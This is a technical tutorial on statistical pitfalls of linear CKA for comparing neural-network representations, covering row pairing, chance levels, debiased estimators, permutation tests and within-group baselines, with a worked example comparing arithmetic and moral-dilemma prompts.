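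Replacing an item with a similar one has little effect on the score because pairs of similar items contribute little to it. Weng and colleagues prove that CKA can be written as a sum over pairs of items, in which each term measures how well the two representations agree about the difference between the items in that pair. Near neighbours differ little, so their terms are small. In a smaller test with 820 images and a non-linear version of CKA, pairs in which one item was among the other's ten nearest caption neighbours made up 1.7% of all pairs but contributed 0.26% of the score.

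An approximate match by topic may therefore be almost as good as an exact one, provided the topics account for most of the variation. A few completely wrong matches lower the score much more, and 10 random mismatches among 50 pairs would remove roughly a third of it. But a high score shows only that the groups agree in broad outline. If a model organised the topics identically in both groups but treated individual problems within each topic very differently, the linear CKA score would barely drop. The percentages come from two networks given descriptions of the same scenes, so they may not hold for two groups of prompts in one language model, although the algebra does.

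### Choosing which conditions become rows

To reduce the effect of within-class variation, a researcher can average over all the inputs in each class and use the averages as rows. Xiao and colleagues' ten classes of sound would then give two matrices of ten rows each, paired by class. Averaging removes most of the within-class variation, but the score then depends on only a few rows and on how the researcher defines the classes.

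Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how much that decision can matter. They asked whether trained speech models capture the acoustic layout of vowels better than simple spectral features do. They could check the answer because the layout can be measured directly from the recordings. Each row was the average of many instances of one vowel. Their main measure was representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two tables of distances between rows, whereas CKA compares tables of inner products.

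The trained models' advantage over the spectral features was 0.0545. When two analysts each pick five English vowels at random, their estimates of this advantage differ by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the advantage itself. The average advantage changed by only 0.005 between 5 and 28 vowels. The ranking of the trained models and spectral features was also unstable with five vowels. The average rank correlation between different choices of five vowels was 0.31, compared with 0.84 for choices of fourteen.

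The scores also depend on how finely the classes are divided. Merging the 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised every representation's score, but it made weak representations look closer to strong ones, because the six weakest gained 0.123 on average and the six strongest only 0.028.

Khaous and Wisniewski ran these tests with RSA, so the sizes may differ for linear CKA. The problem is the same, though, because both measures start from rows that someone has already chosen. Suppose the researcher groups her arithmetic problems into speed, money and geometry, and pairs these topics with three kinds of moral dilemma. Her choice of topics and her choice of pairing could each change the result. There is no obvious reason to pair speed with promises and money with punishment. Even if she can justify the pairing, she should list the topics and repeat the analysis with different subsets of them.

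### Using the steps of a trajectory as rows

The rows can also be layers. Layer 5 of an arithmetic problem is then paired with layer 5 of a moral dilemma, and the two prompts don't need to have anything in common. The score measures whether the activations for the two prompts follow trajectories of the same shape through the layers. The researcher can also average the trajectories within each group and compute a single score for the two averages, instead of scoring every combination of an arithmetic problem and a dilemma.

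This pairing is well defined, but most of the score may come from a drift with depth that is common to all inputs. Suppose that half the variance in each trajectory comes from a drift along one direction that is the same for every prompt, and the other half is spread evenly over ten other directions and is unrelated between prompts. The leading component then has an eigenvalue of 0.5, and the other ten have eigenvalues of 0.05 each. By the formula in the previous section, two such trajectories score at least 0.25/0.275, or 0.91, whether the prompts are about arithmetic or morality. If the drift has 80% of the variance, they score at least 0.99.

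Averaging the trajectories first strengthens the effect. Averaging over 50 prompts divides the variance of the unrelated part by 50 and leaves the common drift unchanged. The two group averages would then score above 0.999 even when the drift accounts for only half the variance in each individual trajectory. Averaging can still be useful because it also removes noise that could hide a consistent difference between the groups, but scores from averaged trajectories cannot be compared with scores from individual ones.

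One remedy is to subtract the common drift, so that each row records how far a prompt departs from the average prompt at that layer. But if the researcher estimates the drift from the two groups she is comparing and then compares their average trajectories, the score will be exactly 1 whatever the data. The overall average is a weighted average of the two group averages, so after the subtraction the average arithmetic trajectory is a negative multiple of the average dilemma trajectory, and their Gram matrices are proportional. She can avoid this by estimating the drift from prompts outside both groups.

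Pairing by depth also assumes that the model reaches the same stage of processing at the same layer for both groups. If it performs the same operations on moral dilemmas two layers later than on the other group, the score may fall. Xiao and colleagues saw signs of such a delay when they compared every layer in one condition with every layer in the other. In the late layers, the highest similarity was between layers at different depths.

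When the rows are tokens, the correspondence is even weaker, and the researcher has to choose a rule for pairing them, such as matching tokens that are equally far through their answers. The interpretation of the score then depends on whether, for example, a token a third of the way through a calculation corresponds to one a third of the way through a moral argument.

### Turning each trajectory into one row

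A researcher can also keep one row per input and put the whole trajectory into that row. For text of varying length, she might divide each answer into ten equal parts, average the activations within each part, and join the ten averages end to end. If the activations have 4,096 dimensions, each answer becomes one row of 40,960 numbers.

This removes the common drift, because each column now records one dimension in one part of the answer, and centring the columns subtracts whatever all the inputs in the group have in common at that stage. Binning also solves the problem of unequal lengths. But the rows are inputs again, so the researcher must again decide which arithmetic problem to pair with which dilemma.

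Joining the parts also discards their order, which is easy to overlook. The inner product of two joined rows is the sum of the inner products of their parts, so the Gram matrix for the whole trajectory is the sum of the ten Gram matrices for the parts:

XX' = X₁X₁' + X₂X₂' + … + X₁₀X₁₀'

CKA's numerator sums comparisons between every part of the arithmetic answers and every part of the dilemma answers, including the beginning of one with the end of the other. Reversing the order of the ten parts in only one group would therefore leave the score unchanged. Parts with larger variance also count for more. If the researcher is interested in the order of processing, she should compute a separate score for each part and then look at the ten scores or average them.

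### Rows in arbitrary order

Linear CKA returns a score even if the researcher pairs the prompts in whatever order they appear in her files, but there is no valid pairing, so the score does not measure similarity. If the order is random, the score is a single draw from the scores that random pairings produce, and it depends more on the sample size and the effective number of dimensions than on any relation between the groups.

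Row order that looks arbitrary often isn't. Files may be sorted by length, difficulty or date, and if both groups share such an order, their rows are accidentally paired. An appendix to *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* gives an example. To test whether a game-playing network represents its training levels in a special way, the appendix compares the network's activations on 1,024 observations from those levels with its activations on 1,024 observations from new levels.

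The scores were low, between 0.020 and 0.144, but they were 13 to 86 standard deviations above the average for shuffled rows. From this comparison alone, one could conclude that the network's representations of old and new levels share a lot of structure.

The author then ran a control with 512 observations per matrix, comparing training levels with new levels and with other observations from training levels. The author first matched rows by timestep (how far into an episode the observation came), then repeated both comparisons with the rows of one matrix shuffled. The table gives the average over three training runs for two games and two network designs. IMPALA is a standard design for these games, and FPN is a variant that combines information at several image scales.

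| Game and network | Training vs new levels, matched | Training vs training levels, matched | Training vs new levels, shuffled | Training vs training levels, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot, IMPALA | 0.259 | 0.251 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| Fruitbot, FPN | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Starpilot, IMPALA | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Starpilot, FPN | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

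With the IMPALA network on Fruitbot, the CKA score was almost the same whether the second set came from new levels (0.259) or training levels (0.251). Shuffling the rows reduced both scores to about 0.04. The scores therefore reflected the timestep, because activations change in a similar way over the course of any episode, and rows matched by timestep share that pattern whichever levels they come from.

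The other three rows are less decisive. With the FPN network on Fruitbot, two sets from training levels scored slightly higher than one set from training levels and one from new levels, as one would expect if the network treated the training levels differently. On Starpilot, all the scores were close to zero. The appendix doesn't report the spread of the matched scores over the three runs, so differences as small as 0.016 can't be interpreted. But shuffling lowered the score in all eight comparisons, by factors of 5.6 to 7.0 on Fruitbot.

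Two further checks showed that the original scores had little to do with the levels. On Fruitbot, the IMPALA network's original score was 3.44 times the FPN network's, but only 1.14 times after each score was divided by that network's average score for shuffled rows. On a third game, changing only the layout in which the observations were collected changed the score by a factor of 4.6 for one network and 6.3 for the other.

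The paper correctly concludes that this comparison has no valid pairing for its research question. Timestep is still a real pairing, of the same kind as layer depth, and would suit a researcher who wanted to know whether activations develop similarly over an episode. The within-group baseline, which compared training levels with training levels, revealed the mistake. The shuffled scores alone would not have revealed it, because a pairing the researcher never intended can raise a score far above chance.

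Searching for the pairing with the highest score doesn't avoid an arbitrary choice, because the search fits the pairing to the data. Even when a true pairing exists, it may not have the highest CKA. In three tests, each with 500 images to match to captions, Weng and colleagues found 126 to 135 swaps of two captions that raised the score above that of the correct pairing. They also ran a standard matching algorithm 1,500 times from random starting points. Every run ended with a higher CKA than the correct pairing, yet the runs recovered only 57% to 65% of the correct matches on average. (They used a non-linear version of CKA here.) For arithmetic problems and moral dilemmas, no true pairing exists, and a high score found this way would be largely a product of the search.

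### Comparing covariances without a pairing

When both groups pass through the same layer of the same network, dimension 700 is the same dimension for an arithmetic problem and a moral dilemma. Kornblith and colleagues did not have this correspondence. It lets a researcher match the columns instead of the rows and test whether the two groups vary along the same directions in activation space.

Let X and Y be the two centred representation matrices, with n_A and n_B rows. The covariance matrix of group A is C_A = X'X/(n_A − 1), a 4,096 by 4,096 table that records how much every two dimensions vary together over the arithmetic problems. C_B is the same for the moral dilemmas. Their cosine similarity is

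S(A, B) = tr(C_A C_B) / (‖C_A‖ ‖C_B‖)

Reordering the rows of X or Y doesn't change either covariance matrix, so the rows don't need to be paired, and the groups can differ in size. The result ranges from 0, when one group varies only in directions orthogonal to those in which the other varies, to 1, when the covariance matrices are proportional.

This measure compares X'X with Y'Y, whereas linear CKA compares XX' with YY'. Apart from a constant factor, the new measure's numerator is ‖XY'‖², the sum of the squared inner products between the centred activations for every arithmetic problem and every moral dilemma. In terms of principal components, the measure has the same form and eigenvalue weighting as the earlier formula for CKA. However, it uses the squared cosine of the angle between two components' directions in activation space instead of their squared correlation over matched rows.

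The two measures can therefore disagree completely. In the earlier four-point example, CKA is 0.5 when the rows are reordered, but covariance similarity is 1. In the earlier example of two groups with the same pattern in orthogonal subspaces, CKA is 1 and covariance similarity is 0. Covariance similarity is a much better measure of whether the model uses the same directions for both groups.

It has limits of its own:

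- It ignores which input lies where. Two groups can vary along the same directions and by the same amounts, while the prompts within them form clusters in one group and a continuous range in the other.
- It applies only where the dimensions correspond. It doesn't change if the researcher rotates both groups together, but it does if she rotates one of them alone, so it cannot compare two separately trained networks.
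- It is even more vulnerable to outlier dimensions than CKA. An outlier raises CKA only if its values correlate over the matched rows, whereas here it's enough for the same dimension to have a large variance in both groups. If one dimension has 50 times the spread of each of the other 4,095, the similarity exceeds 0.999 even when the groups have nothing else in common.
- Like CKA, it discards the distance between the group averages and any difference in overall scale.

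Small samples are a further problem, because they push the result down. For normally distributed activations, two independent samples of n prompts from the same population have an expected similarity of approximately

1 / (1 + (P + 1)/(n − 1))

where P is the population's participation ratio. With 50 prompts in each sample, this is about 0.82 if P is 10 and 0.49 if P is 50. A covariance similarity of 0.5 between arithmetic problems and moral dilemmas could therefore mean that the groups use quite different directions, or it could be what any two sets of 50 arithmetic problems would produce.

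If the same labels apply to both groups, a linear probe can also compare them without pairing rows. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* trains a probe on the changes that each layer makes to the residual stream. The probe learns to identify the abstract rule from sequences in one vocabulary and is tested on sequences in the other. It transferred best in the middle layers, at depths similar to those where CKA between the vocabularies was highest. Successful transfer shows that the two groups encode the rule along at least partly the same directions, which a high CKA score can't establish. The method requires a property that both groups share, and arithmetic problems and moral dilemmas may share few beyond length and topic.

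## How high is linear CKA by chance?

Even unrelated data have a positive linear CKA score on average. The researcher would see this if she shuffled the rows of one group, so that each arithmetic problem was paired with a random moral dilemma. With few rows and many dimensions, the average can be close to 1, so she needs to know it before she can interpret a score of 0.6.

### The average score over all shuffles

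The permutation null is the distribution of CKA scores over random orderings of one matrix's rows. Its mean has an exact formula with a short derivation.

Let K = XX' and L = YY' be the centred Gram matrices for n rows. Shuffling the rows of Y rearranges the entries of L without changing their values, and diagonal entries stay on the diagonal. The norms in CKA's denominator therefore stay the same. Shuffling changes only the numerator, which is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of K and L.

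After a random shuffle, each diagonal position of L is equally likely to hold any of the n diagonal entries, so the expected value of the entry there is tr(L)/n. Multiplying each expected value by the matching diagonal entry of K and summing gives tr(K)tr(L)/n.

Centring makes all the entries of L sum to 0, so the off-diagonal entries sum to −tr(L). There are n(n − 1) of them, and each off-diagonal position has an expected value of −tr(L)/(n(n − 1)). The off-diagonal entries of K sum to −tr(K), so together they contribute tr(K)tr(L)/(n(n − 1)). Adding the two contributions gives

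expected numerator = tr(K) tr(L) / (n − 1)

The trace of K is the sum of its eigenvalues, and its norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing the first by the second gives the square root of the participation ratio (PR), the effective number of dimensions defined earlier. The average score is therefore

expected CKA = √(PR_X × PR_Y) / (n − 1)

*Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) gives the same formula for the RV coefficient, a statistic from the 1970s that equals linear CKA on centred data.

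The formula holds in the four-point example. Both matrices have a participation ratio of 2 and n − 1 is 3, so the formula gives 2/3. Of the 24 possible orderings of Y, 8 make its opposite pairs coincide with those of X and score 1, and the other 16 score 0.5, so the average is also 2/3. The mismatched order's score of 0.5 is therefore below chance, though it could be mistaken for moderate similarity.

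### Few rows and many dimensions

The table shows the chance level for several sample sizes and participation ratios.

| Participation ratios of X and Y | 30 rows | 100 rows | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 5 and 20 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 20 and 20 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

A centred matrix with n rows has a participation ratio of at most n − 1. If both matrices reach that limit, linear CKA is 1 however their rows are paired. Averaging many scores, even 2,500, doesn't lower the chance level, because it is a bias that affects every score.

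The formula uses the participation ratios of the sampled activation matrices, which are lower than the population's when the sample is small. If the activations are normally distributed and the population has a participation ratio of 20, a sample of 30 rows has a ratio of only about 12. Chance CKA is then about 0.40, not the 0.69 that the population ratio would give. Researchers should therefore compute the ratio from the same rows they use for the score.

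Groups with different effective dimensions also have different chance levels. Suppose that, in samples of 50 prompts, arithmetic problems have a participation ratio of 5 and moral dilemmas have a participation ratio of 30. With random pairing, two sets of arithmetic problems score 0.10 on average, two sets of dilemmas score 0.61, and a set of arithmetic problems compared with a set of dilemmas scores 0.25. A researcher who saw only the 0.61 and the 0.25 might conclude that the dilemmas share a structure that arithmetic lacks, even though the rows were paired at random in every comparison.

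### When the rows are layers

A trajectory across 30 layers gives a matrix with 30 rows and thousands of columns, which is more extreme than the worst case in the table. If every row were independent random noise in 4,096 dimensions, two such matrices would have a linear CKA of about 0.99. Independent random vectors in a space that large are almost perpendicular and have almost the same length, so any 30 of them form nearly the same shape, in any order.

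Real layers depend on the ones before them, which usually keeps their participation ratio much lower than 29 and lowers the score after shuffling. But this dependence can also produce a high score in a second way.

Suppose each layer adds an independent random vector to the previous activation, and two prompts' trajectories have no steps in common. In both trajectories, the squared distance between two layers is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them. The trajectories therefore have roughly the same shape even if they move in different directions, and linear CKA does not depend on those directions. Their expected linear CKA is about 0.999 in 4,096 dimensions, and still about 0.93 if the steps are spread evenly over only 50 directions.

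A permutation test does not detect this problem. A random trajectory with 30 rows has a participation ratio of about 2.5, so shuffling the layers gives an average score of only 0.09. The observed score is 0.999, even though the two prompts share nothing except that each activation is the previous one plus something new. Shuffling destroys the layer order that every trajectory has. A fair baseline for a trajectory must keep that order, so it must come from other prompts' trajectories.

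### Debiased CKA

When the rows are prompts, the researcher can remove the bias with a different estimator. The bias comes from the diagonal entries of the Gram matrices, which are positive however the rows are paired. According to Josse and Holmes, Smilde and colleagues deleted the diagonals. In simulations with 20 rows and 100 columns in each matrix, the ordinary coefficient ranged only from 0.85 to 0.99 as the correlation between the matrices increased, while the modified one ranged from 0 to 1.

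Deleting the diagonals still leaves some bias. In the four-point example, the modified coefficient is 1 for 8 orderings and 0 for the other 16, so its average is 1/3 instead of 0. The centring step was designed for matrices with their diagonals present, so the estimator also has to correct for their absence.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, use an unbiased estimator by Song and colleagues that does this. It estimates the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is CKA's numerator apart from a constant factor. The steps are:

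1. Compute the Gram matrices K and L, and set their diagonal entries to zero.
2. Multiply corresponding entries and add up the products. Call the result T.
3. Add up each row of both matrices. Let rᵢ be the sum of row i in K and sᵢ the sum of row i in L, with totals R and S.
4. Combine these as follows:

HSIC(K, L) = [T − 2 Σᵢ rᵢsᵢ / (n − 2) + RS / ((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

Debiased CKA is HSIC(K, L) divided by the square root of HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L). It needs at least four rows.

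For the mismatched four-point example, no pair of points is opposite in both matrices, so T is 0. Every row sums to −1 in both matrices, so the second term is −4 and the third is 16/6, or 2.67. The three terms total −1.33, which divided by 4 is −0.33. Comparing X with itself gives a T of 4 and leaves the other terms the same, so the result is 0.67. Debiased CKA for the mismatched example is therefore −0.33/0.67, or −0.5. The 24 possible orderings give 8 scores of 1 and 16 of −0.5, which average exactly 0.

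The score can be negative because its numerator is no longer a sum of squares. A negative value means the two patterns agree less than they would on average if the rows were shuffled. In the example, points that are opposite each other in X are at right angles in Y. With real data, small negative values are normal when the rows are unrelated, and researchers should not round them up to 0 before averaging.

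If all rows are equally far from their group's average and the two participation ratios are equal, debiased CKA has a simple relation to the ordinary score:

debiased CKA = (CKA − chance) / (1 − chance)

The correction can be large. With 50 prompts per group, an ordinary score of 0.6 becomes about 0.50 if both participation ratios are 10, and about 0.32 if both are 20. When the chance score is 0.99, the estimator divides a tiny difference by 0.01, so small sampling errors change the result a lot. Debiasing also can't correct for the shared order of layers. The two random trajectories would still score close to 1, because their off-diagonal entries match too.

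Nguyen and colleagues adopted the estimator so that they could process data in batches of 256 inputs without the score depending on the batch size. They averaged the HSIC values over batches before taking the ratio. The order matters because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is still biased for this reason, and that averaging HSIC over independent samples before taking the ratio reduces the bias. This bias was usually small in their tests.

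### Shuffled brain recordings

Comparisons between brains and neural networks are especially vulnerable to small-sample bias, because recordings are expensive and each one contains many measurements. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested CKA on random numbers by comparing a matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had the same number of rows but between 10 and 250,000 columns. The ordinary score rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near 0. An approximation they cite gives ordinary scores of about 0.07 for 10 columns, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.71 for 250,000. The score would approach 1 only if both matrices had many more columns than rows.

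Murphy and colleagues then compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. The recordings were functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) for 720 pictures and magnetoencephalography (MEG) for 1,854, with three people in each set. Ordinary CKA gave sizeable scores in both cases. But when they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures, the fMRI scores fell only slightly and the MEG scores did not change.

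Debiased CKA was near 0 for random and shuffled data. With the data in their real order, it was slightly positive for fMRI and about 0 for MEG. It also showed early visual areas resembling the early layers of a network and later areas resembling the later layers. Earlier research had found this pattern, but ordinary CKA had hidden it.

Murphy and colleagues noticed that shuffled recordings scored differently from random numbers, and suggested that ordinary CKA also detects a general structure typical of brain responses. The formula for the permutation mean gives a simpler explanation. Neighbouring parts of the brain respond in similar ways, so real recordings have a lower participation ratio than random numbers in a matrix of the same size. This changes the chance level even if the brain's responses don't resemble the network's.

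### When columns are missing too

Debiased CKA corrects for having few rows. Chun and colleagues point out that it does not correct for having few columns, which is a problem in neuroscience because electrodes reach only a small fraction of the neurons. Missing columns push the score down. If every neuron has the same variance, the expected debiased score is approximately

true CKA / √[(1 + (γ_X − 1)/Q_X)(1 + (γ_Y − 1)/Q_Y)]

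where Q is the number of recorded neurons and γ is the participation ratio of the full population. With 200 neurons and a participation ratio of 300 on each side, two perfectly matched populations would score only 0.40.

The cause resembles that of the row bias. CKA's denominator compares each population with itself, so every recorded neuron is multiplied by itself, which makes the denominator too large. The new estimator removes those products as well. Chun and colleagues tested it on recordings from two monkeys with about 1,000 electrodes each. When they compared separate sets of electrodes from one brain region in one animal, where the true similarity was 1, the new estimator came close to 1 even with few electrodes, while ordinary and debiased CKA were both well below it. Between the two animals, the new estimates were about 0.6 for V1, an early visual area, 0.45 for V4, an intermediate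 one, and 0.3 for IT, a late one.

These results also limit what can be concluded from the brain study by Murphy and colleagues. Debiased CKA gives 0 for random matrices of any width because their true similarity is 0, and reducing 0 by any factor still gives 0. When the true similarity is above 0, the debiased score still depends on how many neurons were recorded.

The researcher in the running example records all 4,096 dimensions, so her columns are complete and she doesn't need this correction for ordinary prompt-by-prompt comparisons. She may need it if she compares covariances. Chun and colleagues compared picture categories this way within one brain region, using the shared neurons as rows and the pictures as columns. In V1, their estimator gave scores near 1 for every pair of categories. The sample had too few pictures, so debiased CKA gave lower scores, which would have wrongly suggested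 that V1 represents the categories differently.

### The row-permutation test

The permutation null also gives a test of whether an observed score is higher than chance. The researcher shuffles the rows of one matrix, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Adding 1 counts the observed ordering as one of the possible orderings, so p is never 0. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/201, or about 0.005. Checking every ordering is impractical beyond about 15 rows. Josse and Holmes warn that tests based on large-sample formulas are accurate only with more than about 300 rows, so shuffling is the better choice for 50 prompts.

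Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn the test into an adjusted score. They use a high percentile of the shuffled scores, usually the 95th, as a threshold, set any score below it to 0, and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. This works for any bounded similarity measure, including those with no known unbiased estimator.

When a researcher computes many scores and reports the highest, that score tends to rise with the number computed, even if all of them are due to chance. Shuffling can also account for this if she repeats the search within every shuffle. For example, if she reports the best match among all pairs of layers, she applies the same shuffle to all the layers of one group and finds the best match again. She then compares her result with the maxima from all the shuffles. If she is looking for a difference and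 reports the layer with the lowest score, her reference has to include that selection too.

Gröger and colleagues used this method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world more similarly as they grow. They compared 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 image-text pairs. The adjustment reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based only on whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Much of the apparent trend in CKA came from larger models tending to have more layers and wider ones.

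### What rejecting the null establishes

A small p-value shows that the rows correspond in some way, but it doesn't measure how similar the groups are. In large samples, the standard deviation of the shuffled scores is about √2/(n − 1), regardless of the participation ratios. With 1,000 rows and participation ratios of 20, shuffled scores average 0.02 with a standard deviation of about 0.0014. A score of 0.03 would then be seven standard deviations above chance, even though the two geometries have almost nothing in common.

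The correspondence may also differ from the one the researcher had in mind. For example, if both groups of prompts were sorted by length, length alone could produce a small p-value.

The test assumes that all orderings are equally likely if the groups are unrelated. Layers and clustered prompts violate this assumption. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that preserve the dependence between rows in such cases. For example, if the researcher has paired prompts by topic, she can shuffle partners only within each topic. Comparing her score with the scores from these shuffles tests whether the individual pairs match more closely than their shared topic would explain.

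A large p-value doesn't show that the groups differ, either. If she splits the arithmetic problems at random into two sets and pairs their rows arbitrarily, the p-value will usually be large even though both sets come from the same group. The test's null hypothesis is about how the rows are paired, so to learn whether group membership matters, she would have to shuffle the group labels or compare the cross-group score with scores from within each group.

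## What is a within-group baseline, and how is one built?

Suppose the researcher gets a cross-group score of 0.35 between arithmetic problems and moral dilemmas. She can't tell whether that is low until she knows how similar two arithmetic problems are to each other. If they also score about 0.35, activations differ that much even between prompts in the same group, and the cross-group score is no evidence that group membership matters.

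A within-group baseline is the CKA score between two sets of inputs from the same group, such as disjoint halves, computed in the same way as the cross-group score it is compared with. The two sets must contain different inputs, because the CKA score between a matrix and itself is 1 for any network.

A raw CKA score can mislead without a within-group baseline. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) compares Mistral-7B's representations of English with those of French and German, matching tokens by position, and finds an average CKA of 0.9997. The paper interprets this as genuine convergence between languages, but the score would be weak evidence of that if unrelated English texts, matched in the same way, also scored above 0.99.

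### Two procedures

If the rows are layers, each prompt has its own matrix, and the researcher can compare prompts one pair at a time:

1. Compute linear CKA between every two different arithmetic problems, and average the 1,225 scores. This is the baseline for group A.
2. Do the same for the 1,225 pairs of moral dilemmas. This is the baseline for group B.
3. Compute linear CKA between every arithmetic problem and every moral dilemma, and average the 2,500 scores. This is the cross-group score.

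She has to leave out each prompt's comparison with itself, which scores 1. Including these scores would raise a baseline of 0.35 to only 0.36 with 50 prompts, but to 0.44 with seven. *Unraveling Syntax* uses the same all-pairs average to compare models instead of prompts. It computes CKA between every two different random seeds within each training condition.

If the rows are prompts, one score requires many prompts, so she has to compare halves of each group instead:

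1. Split the arithmetic problems at random into two halves of 25, and do the same with the moral dilemmas. If the prompts fall into classes, split each class evenly.
2. Pair the rows of the two arithmetic halves by the same rule that pairs rows across groups, and compute CKA. Repeat this for the two dilemma halves.
3. Compute CKA between each arithmetic half and each dilemma half, and average the four scores.
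4. Repeat all of this over a few hundred random splits, and average the two baselines and the cross-group score.

The second procedure also works for average trajectories. She averages the trajectories within each half, which gives one matrix of 33 layers per half. The cross-group score must then also come from averages of 25 prompts, because averaging 50 would remove more of the variation between prompts and raise the score.

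A within-group baseline requires splitting the inputs, not the activation dimensions, because only a comparison between different inputs shows how much the members of a group vary. According to Raju, agreement between halves of the dimensions measures how evenly the geometry of one set of inputs is spread over the representation, whereas a reliability estimate uses all the dimensions each time.

The split-half procedure needs a way to pair prompts within the same group, and some designs don't have one. In the earlier example, each of 50 short stories appears once with an arithmetic question and once with a moral one, and the rows are paired by story. If the researcher split the arithmetic versions into halves, each half would contain different stories, so she couldn't pair them. She should instead write a second arithmetic question and a second moral question for each story. Her baseline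 for arithmetic would then compare the 50 stories under one arithmetic question with the same 50 stories under the other.

### What has to match

The difference between the baselines and the cross-group score reflects group membership only if the researcher holds everything else constant.

The within-group and between-group comparisons must use the same number of rows because the chance level depends on it. If each group's population has a participation ratio of 20, randomly paired prompts give a CKA of about 0.29 with 50 rows and 0.45 with 25 rows. Comparing full groups of 50 with each other, but halves of 25 within each group, would therefore produce a gap of 0.16 even if the prompts had nothing in common.

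The pairing rule matters just as much. If the earlier control experiment on the video game Fruitbot had matched rows by timestep across groups but not within them, the cross-group score would have looked high because of the pairing alone.

The researcher also has to record the same token positions in every prompt, and the prompts should have similar lengths. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* shows that when researchers average activations over a text and compare the averages by cosine similarity, the result depends on the text's length. Python code takes up fewer tokens than equivalent code in other languages, which made Python look like a hub that the other languages resembled. This pattern disappeared under CKA. Prompt length can still affect CKA, however, because it can be a large component of the activations in both groups.

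A shared template can inflate a baseline. Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, found a comparable problem in brain recordings from people looking at photographs of Berlin streets. The scenes were split into two blocks of 28, and the split was the same for every participant. Anything that affected responses to a whole block therefore made participants' responses agree, whatever the photographs showed. A pattern that only separated the two blocks correlated at 0.22 with the measured geometry, which was 78% of the level of agreement between participants. The correlation fell to −0.01 after Tan and Deng subtracted each block's average response.

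Something similar would happen if every arithmetic problem used the same three-sentence template and the moral dilemmas were free-form. Two arithmetic problems would score higher because they share a template, so the gap between the baseline and the cross-group score would partly reflect the template. The best solution is to write both groups in the same template.

Finally, the groups should cover a similar range of topics. If all 50 arithmetic problems are about trains, while the dilemmas cover medicine, war and family life, arithmetic will have the higher baseline because its prompts are more alike. The higher baseline may have nothing to do with how the model does arithmetic.

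### Three cases with the same cross-group score

The following table shows how much the interpretation of a cross-group score of 0.35 depends on the baselines. The last column divides the cross-group score by the geometric mean of the baselines, which is the square root of their product:

ratio = cross-group score / √(baseline A × baseline B)

| Baseline A (arithmetic) | Baseline B (dilemmas) | Cross-group score | Ratio |
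|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

Baselines of 0.90 and 0.88 indicate that the groups diverge. Trajectories are similar among arithmetic problems and among dilemmas, but not between the two groups.

If the baselines are 0.38 and 0.36, a cross-group score of 0.35 gives a ratio of 0.95, which indicates almost no divergence. An arithmetic problem differs from a dilemma about as much as it differs from another arithmetic problem. A ratio near 1 is informative only if the baselines are well above chance, because scores due entirely to chance also give a ratio near 1. If chance accounts for 0.30 of every score, the baselines exceed it by 0.08 and 0.06 and the cross-group score exceeds it by 0.05, so the ratio falls to 0.72. The researcher should therefore use debiased CKA in the ratio when the rows are prompts.

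Baselines of 0.90 for the arithmetic problems and 0.35 for the dilemmas indicate that the dilemmas vary a lot. A dilemma is as unlike another dilemma as it is unlike an arithmetic problem, so the low cross-group score doesn't establish that the network processes the two groups in distinct ways. The ratio of 0.62 doesn't reveal this, because two groups with baselines of 0.56 each would have the same ratio, but with a cross-group score clearly below both baselines. Reporting both baselines lets readers distinguish these cases.

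The two baselines don't fully describe a varied group. Suppose the model processes a third of the dilemmas exactly as it processes arithmetic, so that they score 0.90 with the arithmetic problems and with each other. The remaining dilemmas score 0.075 with arithmetic and with that third, and about 0.49 among themselves. The cross-group average and the baseline for dilemmas are then both 0.35, as in the table. But the same averages could arise if every dilemma scored 0.35 with everything. To check, the researcher can plot all the scores as a grid, with the prompts sorted by group and topic. A subset like this would show up as a block.

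### What the ratio measures

For trajectories, the ratio has an exact geometric meaning. Let g be a prompt's centred Gram matrix over the layers, divided by its Frobenius norm. The CKA score between two prompts is then the inner product of their g matrices, the sum of the products of corresponding entries.

The average of these inner products over all the cross-group pairs equals the inner product of the two groups' average g matrices. Within group A, the average over all pairs of different prompts estimates the squared length of A's average g matrix. So

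ratio ≈ (mean g of A · mean g of B) / (length of mean g of A × length of mean g of B)

which is the cosine similarity between the groups' average patterns. The true ratio for two populations therefore lies between 0 and 1, although sampling error can push an estimate above 1. The baseline for a group measures how consistent its members are: it is 1 if every prompt has the same pattern, and lower the more they vary.

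In the case with baselines of 0.90 and 0.35, the cross-group score would be √(0.90 × 0.35), or 0.56, if the dilemmas were scattered around the same average pattern as the arithmetic problems. The dilemmas are varied, and the actual score of 0.35 means that their average pattern also differs from that of the arithmetic problems. However, the two averages differ no more than two random dilemmas typically do.

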